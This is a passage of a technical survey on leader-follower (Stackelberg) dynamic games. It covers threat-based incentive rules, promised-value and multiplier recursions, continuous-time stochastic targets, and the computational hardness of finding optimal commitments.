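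Basar and Olsder carry out the same steps for linear-quadratic games in continuous time. Let $-Lx$ be the leader's part of the first-best solution and $\bar x$ the path of the state under that solution. The leader announces

$$u = -Lx + P\,(x - \bar x).$$

The added term is zero as long as the follower plays as the leader intends. The matrix $P$ must satisfy linear matrix equations, which may have no solution. With discrete periods, the leader can compute where the state should be now from where it was one period ago, so it needs to remember only the previous state. *Closed-Loop Stackelberg Strategy for Linear-Quadratic Leader-Follower Game* (2022) derives a rule with this one-period memory from Riccati equations.

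When a rule reaches the first-best outcome, the leader never wants to abandon its plan while the follower complies. For example, when $x_1 = 6$, the leader's best last action is $-2$, as planned. The leader therefore needs commitment only to make its threat credible. In the tax game, the government does not reach its first-best value, and it needs commitment to make its promise credible.

The leader can punish a departure only after it happens. If the follower also acted in the last period, the leader could not respond to that action, and the follower would choose whatever was best for itself. Zheng and colleagues therefore require that the leader can still affect the follower's cost after any follower action that affects that cost. In continuous time, the leader's influence must also not fade too much faster than the follower's near the end. When the condition holds, they can spread the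 leader's response over the remaining periods, with more of it in periods where the leader's action matters more to the follower.

The leader needs less commitment if it sees the follower's action before choosing its own in the same period. It can then announce a rule each period for that period only. For linear-quadratic games with strictly convex costs, Zheng and colleagues show that this gives the leader its first-best value from any state. Unlike most leaders, a leader using this strategy would announce the same rules if it started again halfway through. *Model-free Resilient Controller Design based on Incentive Feedback Stackelberg Game and Q-learning* (2024) builds a controller on an affine rule of this kind. The leader still has to follow its announced rule after seeing the follower's action.

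### Which outcomes a rule can induce

Earlier work asked whether the leader can detect the follower's actions and punish departures severely enough. Zheng and colleagues make this precise. A threat is enough if, for every action other than the desired one, the leader has a response that leaves the follower worse off than complying would. The leader does its part if the follower complies and otherwise uses the harmful response.

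If the follower's cost is continuous and strictly convex in both actions and the actions are unbounded, the leader can induce any outcome it likes. Whatever the follower does, the leader can raise the follower's cost without limit by moving far enough in at least one direction, so it can always make deviating from that outcome worse for the follower.

An affine rule also needs $\partial J_F/\partial u_L$ to be nonzero at the desired outcome, since otherwise a small change in the leader's action has no first-order effect on the follower's cost. Suppose the leader in the one-period example wants $u_L = 1$ and $u_F = 1$. The follower's cost is lowest at $u_L = 1$, so the derivative is zero there and no affine rule works. But the leader can still threaten to play $u_L = -1$ if the follower plays anything other than $u_F = 1$, which would raise the follower's cost from 1 to at least 4.

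The tax game fails a different condition of the tangent argument, which is that the firm's payoff must be strictly concave in $\tau$ and $k$ together. The straight line that satisfies the firm's first-order condition at $k = 1$ is $\tau = 1 - k/2$, and under it the firm earns 0 at every level of investment.

Groot and colleagues relax the conditions for affine rules by not requiring the follower's cost to be smooth or convex. Their condition uses the convex hull of the set of outcomes that the follower likes at least as well as the desired one. If the desired outcome is an exposed point of this hull, meaning that some flat surface touches the hull only there, an affine rule exists exactly when such a surface relates the leader's action to the follower's. A leader with several actions to vary can sometimes induce an outcome inside the hull.

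A leader may see only part of what the follower does, for example its total spending but not how it divides the money. The follower then divides the money as it prefers. Zheng and colleagues show that the leader can treat total spending as the follower's action, as long as it accounts for the follower's preferred division. The leader generally cannot achieve the first-best outcome, but the rest of the method still works.

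### When punishments have a limit

Real leaders cannot punish without limit. A tax rate cannot exceed 1 in the tax game, for instance, and the firm can always earn 0 by investing nothing. Averboukh (2014), in *Inverse Stackelberg Solutions for Games with Many Followers*, proves that this kind of guarantee is the only obstacle when the players' actions lie in closed and bounded sets. Let

$$V^- = \max_{u_F}\ \min_{u_L}\ J_F(u_L, u_F)$$

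be the payoff that the follower can secure even if the leader does its worst. The leader can induce an outcome if and only if it gives the follower at least $V^-$.

The theorem shows that the tax rule at the start of this section is the best possible. The firm's guaranteed payoff is 0, so any outcome the government can induce satisfies $(1-\tau)k - k^2/2 \ge 0$. Revenue $\tau k$ is then at most $k - k^2/2$, which is never more than 1/2.

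With several followers, each must get at least what it could secure given what the others do. In a dynamic game, this must hold at every moment, or a follower would deviate when its remaining payoff fell below its guarantee. Finite stochastic games also require computing the worst punishment from each state.

In the lake game, the leader can remove silt but cannot add any, so its worst punishment is refusing to help. The leader's first-best outcome, in which the follower clears all 10 tonnes at once, would cost the follower 100. The follower would refuse, because working alone would cost it only 60.

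If the leader can react to the silt that remains, it does best to remove 0.98 tonnes in the first period and promise to remove 1.14 in the second if exactly 2.64 tonnes are left, and none in the second otherwise. To get this help, the follower removes 6.38 tonnes in the first period, compared with 5.00 under the best fixed schedule. The leader's cost falls from 16.7 to 9.8, and the follower's rises from 41.7 to 48.8, the same as if it went without the help.

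The leader is tempted to break both parts of this rule. When 2.64 tonnes are left, it would rather remove 0.53 than the 1.14 it promised. If the follower had fallen short, the leader would rather help a little than refuse.

### Noise and private information

The method works only if the leader can recognise a departure. In the two-period example, the leader can tell from a state of 7 instead of 6 that the follower chose $-9$. If random shocks also move the state, the follower may have chosen $-10$ and a shock may have raised the state to 7.

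Staňková and De Schutter explain that without noise a strategy has many equivalent descriptions, and the leader can choose the one that gives the follower the right incentives. With noise in the state, each strategy has only one description, so this freedom disappears. In their example, the follower chooses $v$, the leader then sees the state and chooses $u$, and

$$x_2 = x_1 - v + \theta_1, \qquad x_3 = x_2 - u + \theta_2,$$

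where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are shocks that average zero. The follower minimises the expected value of $x_3^2 + v^2$, and the leader minimises that of $x_3^2 + 2u^2 + v^2$. The leader's first-best solution is $v = 0.4x_1$ followed by $u = x_2/3$. (Staňková and De Schutter print a different fraction for $v$ because of a slip in the algebra.)

If the leader sees $v$ as well as the state, the rule

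$$u = \tfrac{1}{3}x_2 + \tfrac{1}{3}(v - 0.4x_1)$$

induces this solution, and the shocks do not matter. If it sees only the state, it cannot respond to the follower without also responding to the shock. Many linear rules still induce $v = 0.4x_1$, but only the constant $u = 0.2x_1$ also keeps the leader's own action at its first-best average. A leader that uses it gives up adjusting to the first shock, which raises its expected cost by a third of that shock's variance. The best linear rule is a compromise that falls short of the first-best value. In continuous time, a leader that sees only a noisy record of the follower's effort needs rules that depend on the whole record, like those that Hernández and colleagues study.

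The follower may also know something that the leader does not. Ho and colleagues give the example of a government that wants to divide the cost of a public project according to how much each participant benefits. It cannot check the benefits that participants declare, so each has a reason to understate its own. But the government can announce a rule for how its decision will depend on the declarations, chosen so that each participant does best by being honest. Staňková and De Schutter note that their procedure does not cover such cases, because it assumes that the leader knows everything the follower knows.

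### Costly threats and the choice of a rule

Carrying out a threat can also hurt the leader. In the two-period example, if the follower chooses $-9$ instead of $-10$, the leader must play 8 under its rule. This moves the state from 7 to 15 and brings the leader's total cost to 533. If the leader abandoned the rule and chose its best action at that point, its total cost would be 213. A follower that doubts the leader will carry out the threat has little reason to comply. Ho and colleagues warn that such threats may not be believable and advise leaders to avoid them.

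Many rules induce the same outcome, so the leader can often choose a gentler one. In the one-period example, the follower chooses 1 under both the straight-line rule $u_L = u_F - 1$ and the threat to play $u_L = 0$ if $u_F = 1$ and $u_L = -1$ otherwise. If the follower mistakenly chooses 0.9, the leader loses 0.02 under the straight-line rule and 1.01 under the threat.

The threat has an advantage if the leader has misjudged the follower. Suppose the follower wants $u_L$ to be 1.1 instead of 1. Under the threat it still chooses $u_F = 1$, but under the straight-line rule it chooses $u_F = 1.05$ and the leader loses 0.005. A curve that has the same slope as the line at $u_F = 1$ but bends away from the follower's preferred outcomes lies between the two. Groot and colleagues describe work by Cansever and Basar that adds such curvature to make the follower's response less sensitive to errors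 in the leader's estimate of the follower's costs. They note that this work does not calculate how much the leader loses when the estimate is wrong.

When the leader and follower each have several actions, even the affine rule for a given outcome is not unique. Groot and colleagues characterise all such rules, so a leader can choose one that respects limits on its actions or tolerates mistakes. Their survey found that most earlier studies ignored such limits, and that few examined how much a leader loses when it can only use an approximate rule.

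Incentives are often payments that the leader has to fund. Matt, Bolognani and Dörfler (2026), in *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control*, point out that most of the earlier literature starts from a desired outcome and leaves out this cost. Their example is the Swiss electricity grid operator, which pays power plants and local grid companies to help keep the voltage stable. The payment depends on the voltage and on what the participant does, and its formula stays the same for long periods while participants respond to changing conditions.

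In Matt and colleagues' model, the leader pays a price per unit of the follower's effort, and the price is proportional to the gap between the state and its target. The follower considers only its immediate profit, so its effort is proportional to the gap too. For one state variable and a long horizon, they find that the leader's best pricing formula does not depend on the follower's cost of effort, so the leader need not know that cost. They have not extended the result to a follower that plans ahead, which might let the gap persist because a larger gap means a higher price.

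## Keeping track of what the follower was promised

Choosing the outcome first works well when the leader can enforce it with a threat. If noise hides the follower's action, or a limit on punishment puts the first-best outcome out of reach, the leader has to compare many rules, each of which can depend on the whole history. Dynamic programming would make this comparison manageable, but it failed in the tax game because the capital stock does not record what the government promised.

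The remedy is to record the promised value $w$, the payoff that the government still owes the firm once the firm has invested $k$. Here $w$ is what the firm keeps after tax. In the second period the government inherits the pair $(k, w)$, must leave the firm $w$, and collects $k - w$. In the first period it chooses $k$ and $w$ together, and the firm must be willing to invest $k$ in return for $w$.

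Under a fixed rate, the firm invests $k$ only if the rate is $1-k$, which leaves the firm with $w = k^2$. Revenue is then $k - k^2$, with a maximum of 1/4 at $k = 1/2$. If the government can instead take everything from a firm that invests any other amount, the firm is willing to invest $k$ as long as $w \ge k^2/2$. Leaving the firm with the minimum gives revenue of $k - k^2/2$, with a maximum of 1/2 at $k = 1$. Working backwards gave zero revenue before, but now gives the best plan under either kind of commitment.

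The government still has to be bound, because at $k = 1/2$ and $w = 1/4$ it would prefer to set $w = 0$.

### Two constraints on every promise

In a longer game, suppose the state moves from $x$ to $x'$ with probability $P(x' \mid x, u, v)$ and both players discount the future by $\beta$. The leader sees the state but not the follower's action. It enters each period with a state $x$ and a promise $w$, and it chooses its own action $u$, the action $v$ that it wants from the follower, and a new promise $w'(x')$ for every state that might come next. Its value function has two arguments:

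$$W(x,w) = \max_{u,\,v,\,w'} \Big\{ g_L(x,u,v) + \beta \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u,v)\, W\big(x', w'(x')\big) \Big\}.$$

The promise-keeping constraint requires the leader to deliver exactly what it owes, partly now and partly through new promises:

$$w = g_F(x,u,v) + \beta \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u,v)\, w'(x').$$

The incentive constraint makes $v$ a best response. For every other action $\hat v$,

$$w \ \ge\ g_F(x,u,\hat v) + \beta \sum_{x'} P(x' \mid x,u,\hat v)\, w'(x').$$

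The leader must also be able to keep each new promise, so $w'(x')$ must be a value that some continuation of the game would give the follower.

It is enough to check one-period departures, because the leader will honour $w'(x')$ however the follower reached $x'$. A follower that has departed once therefore faces the same choices afterwards as one that has not.

At the first date the leader has no promise to keep, so it picks the $w$ that maximises $W(x_0, w)$, or the best $w$ the follower will accept if the follower can refuse to play. The leader is later tempted to break its commitment only because restarting the game would let it pick $w$ again. In the duopoly, the follower's planned change in output played the role of $w$. It recorded only the value to the follower of one more unit of output, which was enough because the leader's schedule did not react to the follower's actions.

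### Paying a worker for results

Suppose an owner, the leader, employs a worker, the follower, for two periods, and neither discounts the future. In each period the worker can either work and succeed with probability 3/4, or shirk and succeed with probability 1/4. Working lowers the worker's utility by 1. The owner sees only whether the worker succeeds. A wage of $r^2$ gives the worker a utility of $r$, so the worker dislikes risk. Success is valuable enough that the owner always wants the worker to work, and the worker takes the job only if the total expected utility from wages, minus the cost of effort, is at least 4.

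Start with the second period and a promise of $w$. Working raises the chance of success by one half and costs 1, so the utility from pay must be 2 higher after success than after failure. Promise-keeping then fixes the two levels at $w + 1.5$ and $w - 0.5$. The expected wage is

$$(w+1)^2 + 0.75.$$

The owner would pay $(w+1)^2$ if it could watch the worker. The other 0.75 compensates the worker for carrying risk.

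In the first period the owner can reward success in two ways, with a higher wage now and with a larger promise for later. Only their sum has to be 2 higher after success than after failure. Since the cost of each rises with its square, the owner does best to split this difference equally between the two.

| | Wage in period 1 | Promise for period 2 | Period 2 wage if the worker succeeds | Period 2 wage if the worker fails |
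|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success in period 1 | 10.56 | 2.25 | 14.06 | 3.06 |
| Failure in period 1 | 5.06 | 1.25 | 7.56 | 0.56 |

The expected wage bill is 19.125, compared with 19.5 for repeating the best one-period contract and 18 if the owner could watch the worker. Memory therefore removes a quarter of the extra cost of hidden effort.

A worker who succeeds in the second period earns almost twice as much if the first period was also a success, although the job is the same. After a first-period success, the owner expects to pay 11.31 in the second period. A worker owed only 1.25 would do the same job for 5.81, so the owner would gain by ignoring the first success.

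### From promises to multipliers

This approach to contracts goes back to *On Repeated Moral Hazard with Discounting* (Spear and Srivastava, 1987), which studies an employer and a worker who deal with each other forever. It shows that the best contract is stationary once the worker's expected future utility is a state variable. Instead of tracking an ever longer record of results, the contract can use a single rule that takes the current promise and returns a wage, an effort level and the next promise. This reduces the many-period problem to a one-period problem.

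An infinite game has no last period from which to work out which promises the leader can keep. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990), in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, gave an iterative procedure for finding the corresponding set of payoffs in repeated games where players see only a noisy public signal of what the others did. Levin (2006), in *Repeated Games II*, gives the example of firms that choose their output privately and then all see the market price. A payoff belongs to the set if today's actions, together with promises from the same set, can deliver it. The procedure starts with a set that is certainly too large and repeatedly removes the payoffs that fail this test until none fail. Nobody commits in these games, so each promise also has to suit the player who makes it, whereas with a committed leader only the follower's incentives matter.

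Marcet and Marimon (1998), in *Recursive Contracts*, carry a multiplier forward instead of a promised value. Suppose the follower, or any other party, must expect at least $d_t$ from every date $t$ onward:

$$\sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \beta^n h_{t+n} \ \ge\ d_t,$$

where $h_t$ is its payoff at date $t$. Let $\gamma_t \ge 0$ be the multiplier on this constraint and $r_t$ the leader's own payoff. The Lagrangian contains the payoff $h_t$ once for each constraint at or before date $t$. Collecting those terms gives

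$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \beta^t \big\{ r_t + \mu_{t+1} h_t - \gamma_t d_t \big\}, \qquad \mu_{t+1} = \mu_t + \gamma_t, \qquad \mu_0 = 0.$$

The expression in braces no longer contains future payoffs. The leader acts as if it cared about the follower, with a weight $\mu$ that grows each time a constraint binds. The problem is recursive in $x$ and $\mu$, but the Bellman equation is replaced by a saddle-point equation, with a maximum over actions and a minimum over multipliers.

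One of their examples is a partnership whose members pool their income and can leave at any time. Suppose there are two partners with logarithmic utility and equal initial weights of 1, so each consumes half of what they share. One then has a run of good luck and would do better alone. If a weight of 1.5 is just enough to keep the lucky partner, its share rises to 60 percent and stays there after the luck has passed, until either partner is about to leave. A planner that ignored the past would set $\mu$ back to zero and return to equal shares. Marcet and Marimon describe time inconsistency as the temptation to do this.

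The multiplier has the advantage of starting at zero, whereas one learns the best initial promise only by solving the problem. Marcet and Marimon add that it is often hard even to bound the range in which that promise lies. Their method also does not need the set of promises that the leader can keep. The 1998 paper assumes that everyone sees everything, so it does not cover the worker's hidden effort. In the later version, Marcet and Marimon (2019) present the method as a way to compute solutions for a large class of dynamic contracts.

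A multiplier can replace a promise because it is the slope of the leader's value function with respect to $w$. If that function is linear over some range, all the promises in that range share one slope, and the multiplier no longer determines which promise the leader made. For instance, if two partners have linear utility, every division of income can give the same total utility, so equal weights are consistent with all of them. Cole and Kubler identify this failure in *Recursive Contracts, Lotteries, and Weakly Concave Pareto Sets* and extend the method to cover it.

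### A promise that has to come true

In continuous time, the promise changes at every instant. The work of Hernández and colleagues, which borrows from the theory of continuous-time employment contracts, shows how to handle a leader that sees the whole path of the output but not the shocks behind it. Their example is a game in which the players control only the drift of the output. In the version below, the output $x$ starts at 0 and follows

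$$dx = (u+v)\,dt + \sigma\,dB, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1,$$

where $dB$ is a random shock and $\sigma$ its size. The leader's effort $u$ lies between $-2$ and 2, and the follower's effort $v$ between 0 and 2. Both players want a high final output, and each pays for its own effort:

$$J_L = E\Big[x_1 - \tfrac12\int_0^1 u^2\,dt\Big], \qquad J_F = E\Big[x_1 - \tfrac12\int_0^1 v^2\,dt\Big].$$

Let $w_t$ be what the follower expects to get from date $t$ onward. One would normally compute it backwards, starting from $w_1 = x_1$ at the end. Hernández and colleagues run it forwards. The leader picks an initial promise $w_0$ and then chooses, at every moment, its own effort and a sensitivity $s$, which is the amount by which the promise moves when output moves by one unit. The promise follows

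$$dw = -\max_v\big\{(u+v)s - \tfrac12 v^2\big\}\,dt + s\,dx.$$

The leader can compute this from output alone. The follower gains $s$ for each unit of output that it adds, so its best effort is $v = s$, or the nearest value between 0 and 2. This replaces the incentive constraint. Substituting the best response gives

$$dw = \tfrac12 v^2\,dt + s\sigma\,dB,$$

which replaces promise-keeping. On average the promise rises just fast enough to repay the follower for its effort.

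The last condition is that the promise must equal the follower's reward at the end, which is the output, so $w_1 = x_1$ whatever the shocks have been. Probability theorists call this a stochastic target. Hernández and colleagues prove that the leader's best choice of $w_0$, $u$ and $s$ subject to the target gives it the same value as its best rule in the original game. Their theorem also covers games in which both players can change the size of the shocks. The leader then needs one more control, because the follower must also be willing to choose the intended level of risk.

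Giving the follower incentives hurts the leader because the leader has to meet the target. Suppose $s = 2$, and halfway through the game bad luck lowers output by 0.1. The promise falls by 0.2. The lost output accounts for half of that, and the leader has to take the other 0.1 from the follower, for example by working 0.2 less than planned for the remaining half of the game. After good luck, the leader has to work harder than it would like. If $s = 1$, the promise moves one for one with output and the leader never has to adjust, but then the follower makes only the effort it would make anyway.

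The leader also has to avoid promises that it cannot keep. The least it can leave the follower is what the follower gets if the leader plays $-2$ until the end, and the most is what it gets if the leader plays 2. The follower's best effort against either is 1, so

$$x - 1.5\,(1-t) \ \le\ w \ \le\ x + 2.5\,(1-t).$$

In general these two limits are unknown functions, each of which solves its own Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman equation. If the promise reaches a limit, the leader must set $s = 1$ and keep its own effort at $-2$ or $2$ for the rest of the game.

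Between the limits the leader faces an ordinary control problem with the states $x$ and $w$. In this example only the gap $m = w - x$ matters, so the leader's value is $x + F(t,m)$, and $F$ satisfies

$$-\frac{\partial F}{\partial t} = \max_u\Big\{u(1-F_m) - \tfrac12u^2\Big\} + \max_s\Big\{v(1-F_m) + \tfrac12 v^2F_m + \tfrac12\sigma^2(s-1)^2F_{mm}\Big\},$$

where $v$ is the follower's response to $s$ and the subscripts denote derivatives. The last term is the cost of letting luck move the gap, since $F_{mm}$ is negative. On the lower limit $F = -3(1-t)$, and on the upper limit $F = 1-t$. Having solved for $F$, the leader chooses the starting gap that makes $F(0,m)$ largest. The equation has no known explicit solution.

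The resulting rule gives the leader's effort as a function of $t$, $x$ and $w$. It still depends on the past, because $w$ depends on the path output took to reach $x$, but the single number $w$ is all the leader needs to know about that path.

### What each kind of information is worth

The same game shows how much the leader gains from what it can observe.

| What the leader's effort can depend on | Follower's effort | Leader's value | Follower's value |
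|---|---|---|---|
| The date (open-loop), or current output without commitment (feedback) | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Current output and the shocks, with a limit on how strongly it reacts | 2 until $t = 0.31$, then falling to 1 | 2.12 | 1.25 |
| The whole path of output and the shocks | 2 | 2.5 | 1 |

The leader's effort is 1 in every row. In the first row, the follower can't affect the leader's effort, so it weighs one unit of output against its own cost and chooses 1.

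In the second row the leader announces

$$u = 1 + k\,(x - x^*),$$

where $x^*$ is the output that the shocks so far would have produced if the follower had done its part. An extra unit of output at date $t$ makes the leader work harder, which raises output further, and by the end the unit has grown to $e^{k(1-t)}$. The follower's effort is therefore $e^{k(1-t)}$, or 2 if that is smaller. The incentive fades towards the end because the leader has less time to react.

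A larger $k$ is always better for the leader, so the problem has no solution until something limits $k$. Lü and colleagues report that Bensoussan, Chen and Sethi limited it by allowing only rules that are linear in the state and have a bounded slope. Here the limits on the leader's effort bound $k$. At $k = \ln 2.75 \approx 1.01$, a follower that did nothing would push the leader's effort to exactly $-2$ by the end. With this $k$, the follower's total effort is 1.62 and the leader's value is 2.12. The general formula that Hernández and colleagues print for this case has a sign reversed and would give 0.14, but the formula in their appendix is correct. Hernández and colleagues could not solve the memoryless problem without the restriction on the rule.

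In the third row the leader can infer the follower's effort exactly, and it cuts its own effort from 1 to 0.5 whenever the follower's effort is not 2. This policy makes complying as good for the follower as its best alternative, and the leader gets its first-best value.

A leader that sees the path of output but not the shocks gets between 1.5 and 2.5, depending on $\sigma$, which does not affect the other rows. Small shocks reduce its payoff only slightly. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the leader can set $s = 2$ until $t = 0.8$ and then lower it steadily to 1. This yields about 2.36, ignoring the occasional run of shocks that would push the leader's effort past a limit. The leader has to lower $s$ near the end because a late shock leaves little time to fulfill the promise.

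Large shocks remove most of the advantage. To raise the follower's effort above 1, the leader must let the gap between the promise and the output move with luck, by $\sigma(s-1)$ per unit of shock. The target requires that this extra variation show up later in the players' efforts. The follower's effort can absorb only a little, since the part of its payoff that comes from its own effort, $v - v^2/2$, always lies between 0 and 1/2. The leader's effort has to absorb the rest, at a cost of at least half the variance. It follows that the leader's value is at most

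$$1.5 + \frac{1}{4\sigma} + \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}.$$

At $\sigma = 2$ this is 1.75, well below the 2.12 that a leader who can see the shocks gets from a rule without memory.

Hernández and colleagues solved the equations numerically for $\sigma = 1$, an initial output of 1 and a follower whose effort is capped at 3. They report that the leader's value was higher than under the bounded memoryless rule and lower than the first-best value, whether its own effort was capped at 10 or 15. From the formulas, the memoryless rule gives 3.73 with the cap at 10 and 3.83 with the cap at 15, open-loop commitment gives 2.5, and the first-best value is 4.5. Hernández and colleagues caution that other parameters might reverse the ranking, and they expect the leader's value to approach 4.5 as the cap on its effort rises.

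The bound casts doubt on both findings. For this version of the game, the bound is 4.0 however hard the leader can work, so the value cannot approach 4.5. A tighter form of the same argument, which accounts for how the follower's effort and its payoff vary together, lowers the bound to about 3.70, below both values for the memoryless rule. The ranking may come from the numerical method, since Hernández and colleagues mention that stability problems limited how far they could refine their grid.

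### What the extra state costs

The promise adds a dimension to the leader's problem, so a grid with 100 points for each variable becomes 100 times larger. Several followers with different incentives would each need their own promise.

The leader must also find the set of promises it can keep before it can solve for its best rule, because the edges of that set supply the boundary conditions. The edges are straight lines in the drift-control game, but in general they may have kinks or jumps. The theorem that turns a solution of the equations into an optimal rule assumes that the solution is smooth and that some choice attains the maximum at every point. Hernández and colleagues mention an alternative, developed by Dayanıklı and Laurière for games with a very large number of followers, that drops the exact target and penalises the leader for missing it. This avoids computing the edges, but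 the leader then keeps its promise only approximately.

The device also requires the two players to agree about what the future is worth to the follower. The owner and the worker in the example agree because effort in one period has no effect on the chance of success in the next. Suppose instead that a worker who shirks in the first period is also less likely to succeed in the second. An owner who wrongly believes that the worker worked would then overestimate what its promise is worth to the worker. One number is no longer enough, so the owner has to keep track of what its plan would be worth both to a worker who had shirked and to one who had not.

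## Why finite games are hard

Adding a promise to the state makes a finite game infinite, because a promise can take any value in a range. A leader in a stochastic game could avoid this if it always had an optimal policy that was stationary, meaning that it depended only on the current state. In *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, Vorobeychik and Singh (2012) claimed to prove that such a policy exists for every discounted game with finitely many states and actions. They later published a corrected version, in which they call the theorem false and give a counterexample that Vincent Conitzer suggested.

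The claim was plausible because every such game has an equilibrium in which both players use stationary policies if neither can commit. The argument is correct for the follower. If the leader commits to a stationary policy, the follower faces an ordinary control problem with finitely many states, so it has a best response that is stationary and does not randomise. The argument fails for the leader, because the leader's policy in a Stackelberg equilibrium need not be a best response to the follower's.

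### A threat that needs memory

Conitzer's game passes through three states in order, whatever the players do. With illustrative numbers, the payoffs are as follows.

| State | Whose action matters | Action | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The follower's | L | −100 | 1 |
| 1 | The follower's | R | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The leader's | U | 0 | −100 |
| 2 | The leader's | D | 0 | 0 |
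| 3 (forever) | Nobody's | Any | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both players discount the future by 0.9. Under a stationary policy, the leader plays U in state 2 with some fixed probability $q$. The follower expects to lose $90q$ whatever it does in state 1, so it plays L to gain the extra 1, and the leader loses 100.

Now suppose the leader announces that it will play U if the follower played L, and D otherwise. L is then worth $1 - 90 = -89$ to the follower and R is worth 0, so the follower plays R and the leader loses nothing. Playing U after L only 2 percent of the time would still deter the follower from L, which would gain it 1 but lose it 1.8 on average. Replacing 100 with a large enough number makes the best stationary policy arbitrarily bad for the leader. A rule that depends on the date as well as the state does no better than a stationary policy, because play always reaches state 2 in period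 2.

A stationary policy cannot carry out the leader's threat because state 2 is the same after L as after R. Splitting state 2 into two states, one for each action, would let a stationary policy in the enlarged game carry it out. But the number of histories grows quickly. If each player has two actions, there are $4^{20}$ possible histories of 20 periods, about a trillion.

Vorobeychik and Singh identify two mistakes in their proof. The first was to assume that a single policy is best for the leader from every state. This fails in the tax game, where the best rate changes once the firm has invested. The second was to use backward induction, which settles state 2 before state 1. In state 2 the leader is indifferent between U and D, so backward induction gives no reason to make that choice depend on what the follower did earlier.

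### Where stationary policies are enough

In a zero-sum game, the leader has a stationary policy that guarantees it the value of the game, and the follower has one that prevents the leader from getting more, even if the leader's policy depends on the whole history. So neither memory nor moving first helps the leader.

Stationary policies are also enough in a team game, where both players have the same payoffs and the same discount factor. Vorobeychik and Singh prove this by treating each pair of actions as one action of a single decision-maker, who has an optimal stationary policy that does not randomise. Each player carries out its own half of that policy. The follower has no better reply, because a better reply would raise the common payoff above its maximum. The discount factors have to match, because a less patient follower would sometimes take a small payoff now when the leader would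 rather wait.

A third exception is a myopic follower, one that cares only about its payoff in the current period. Its best responses to the leader's mixture $x$ in state $s$ form a set $BR_s(x)$ that does not depend on what the leader will do later. The leader's value therefore satisfies an ordinary Bellman equation,

$$W(s) = \max_{x,\ v \in BR_s(x)} \Big\{ g_L(s,x,v) + \beta \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, x, v)\, W(s') \Big\},$$

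and a stationary policy solves it. This assumes that both players see the state and that the follower breaks ties in favour of the leader's long-run payoff.

Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making*, prove a version of this for a leader that influences the follower only through information. For example, a navigation app that knows the traffic might commit to a rule for what it tells the driver. Against a myopic follower, they compute the best rule quickly by linear programming. They point out that the myopic assumption also fits a stream of short-lived followers, such as ride-sharing users who each act once and leave.

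A myopic follower makes the leader's problem easier to solve but can leave the leader worse off. In Conitzer's game, a myopic follower plays L whatever the leader threatens. The leader therefore loses 100 under every policy, which is the only reason a stationary policy is optimal.

### Hardness with and without memory

Outside these cases, the question is how hard it is to find the best commitment of a given kind. Computer scientists usually call an algorithm fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that such algorithms solve. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP.

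To prove that a class of games is NP-hard, one takes a problem already known to be NP-hard and turns each instance of it into a game whose best commitment gives the answer. Letchford and colleagues did this for stochastic games in 2012, with the results below.

| What the leader can remember | Leader cannot signal | Leader can signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (stationary policy) | NP-hard | NP-hard |
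| A fixed number of past periods | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| The whole history | NP-hard | Left open, but with an approximate method |

The hardness results hold for every positive discount factor. Only a leader that has both unlimited memory and the ability to signal escapes them.

### Packing a knapsack with threats

The result for a leader with unlimited memory and no signals comes from the knapsack problem. Each item has a value and a weight, and the task is to choose the most valuable set whose total weight stays within a limit. Suppose the limit is 8 and there are three items.

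| Item | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 3 |

The best choice is A and C, with a value of 10 and a weight of 8. Picking the items with the most value per unit of weight would give C and B, worth only 9.

In the corresponding game, the follower first chooses whether to quit or enter. Quitting gives the follower −8 and the leader 0. If the follower enters, chance picks one of the three items with equal probability. The payoffs below leave out discounting, which Letchford and colleagues cancel by scaling up later payoffs.

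Suppose chance picks A. If the follower takes the item, the leader gains 18, three times A's value, and the follower loses 15, three times A's weight. If the follower passes, the leader gets 0 and chooses whether to punish the follower (it loses 15) or let it go (it loses nothing). If the leader has committed to punish, the follower loses 15 whatever it does, so it breaks the tie in the leader's favour and takes the item. If the leader has committed to let it go, the follower passes.

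Items B and C work the same way, with payoffs of 15 and −12 for B, and 12 and −9 for C. Since each item comes up a third of the time, committing to punish on an item adds its value to the leader's expected payoff and subtracts its weight from the follower's. The follower enters only if the total weight is at most 8.

| Items on which the leader punishes | Follower's payoff from entering | Follower's choice | Leader's payoff |
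|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Enter | 0 |
| B, C | −7 | Enter | 9 |
| A, C | −8 | Enter | 10 |
| A, B | −9 | Quit | 0 |
| A, B, C | −12 | Quit | 0 |

The leader's best commitment is therefore the best way to pack the knapsack. Punishing on A half the time does not help, because the follower would lose only 7.5 on average by passing. It would pass, and the leader would get nothing from A while still making entry less attractive. A leader that can signal could ask for the item only some of the time, so this reduction does not apply to such a leader.

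Remembering the past does not help either, because play can reach each of the leader's decisions in only one way. The result also does not depend on favourable ties. If the follower's cost were slightly higher for punishment than for taking the item, and 8.5 for quitting, every preference in the argument would be strict.

The example also shows why promised values do not make the problem easy. Once the follower has entered, the leader can compute its highest payoff as a function of the payoff it owes the follower. This function has eight steps, one for each subset of the three items, and each additional item can double the number of steps.

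### A formula inside a game

The hardness proofs for a leader with limited memory reduce from 3SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to a set of variables satisfies every clause in a list. Each clause joins three conditions with "or", as in "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true".

The game first moves to the state of a randomly chosen clause. There, the leader picks one of the clause's three parts and the follower picks a column, with two columns for each part. Some columns lead to a state for the variable in the corresponding part, where only the leader acts. The leader plays "true", which gives the follower 1, or "false", which gives the follower 0, and the game ends.

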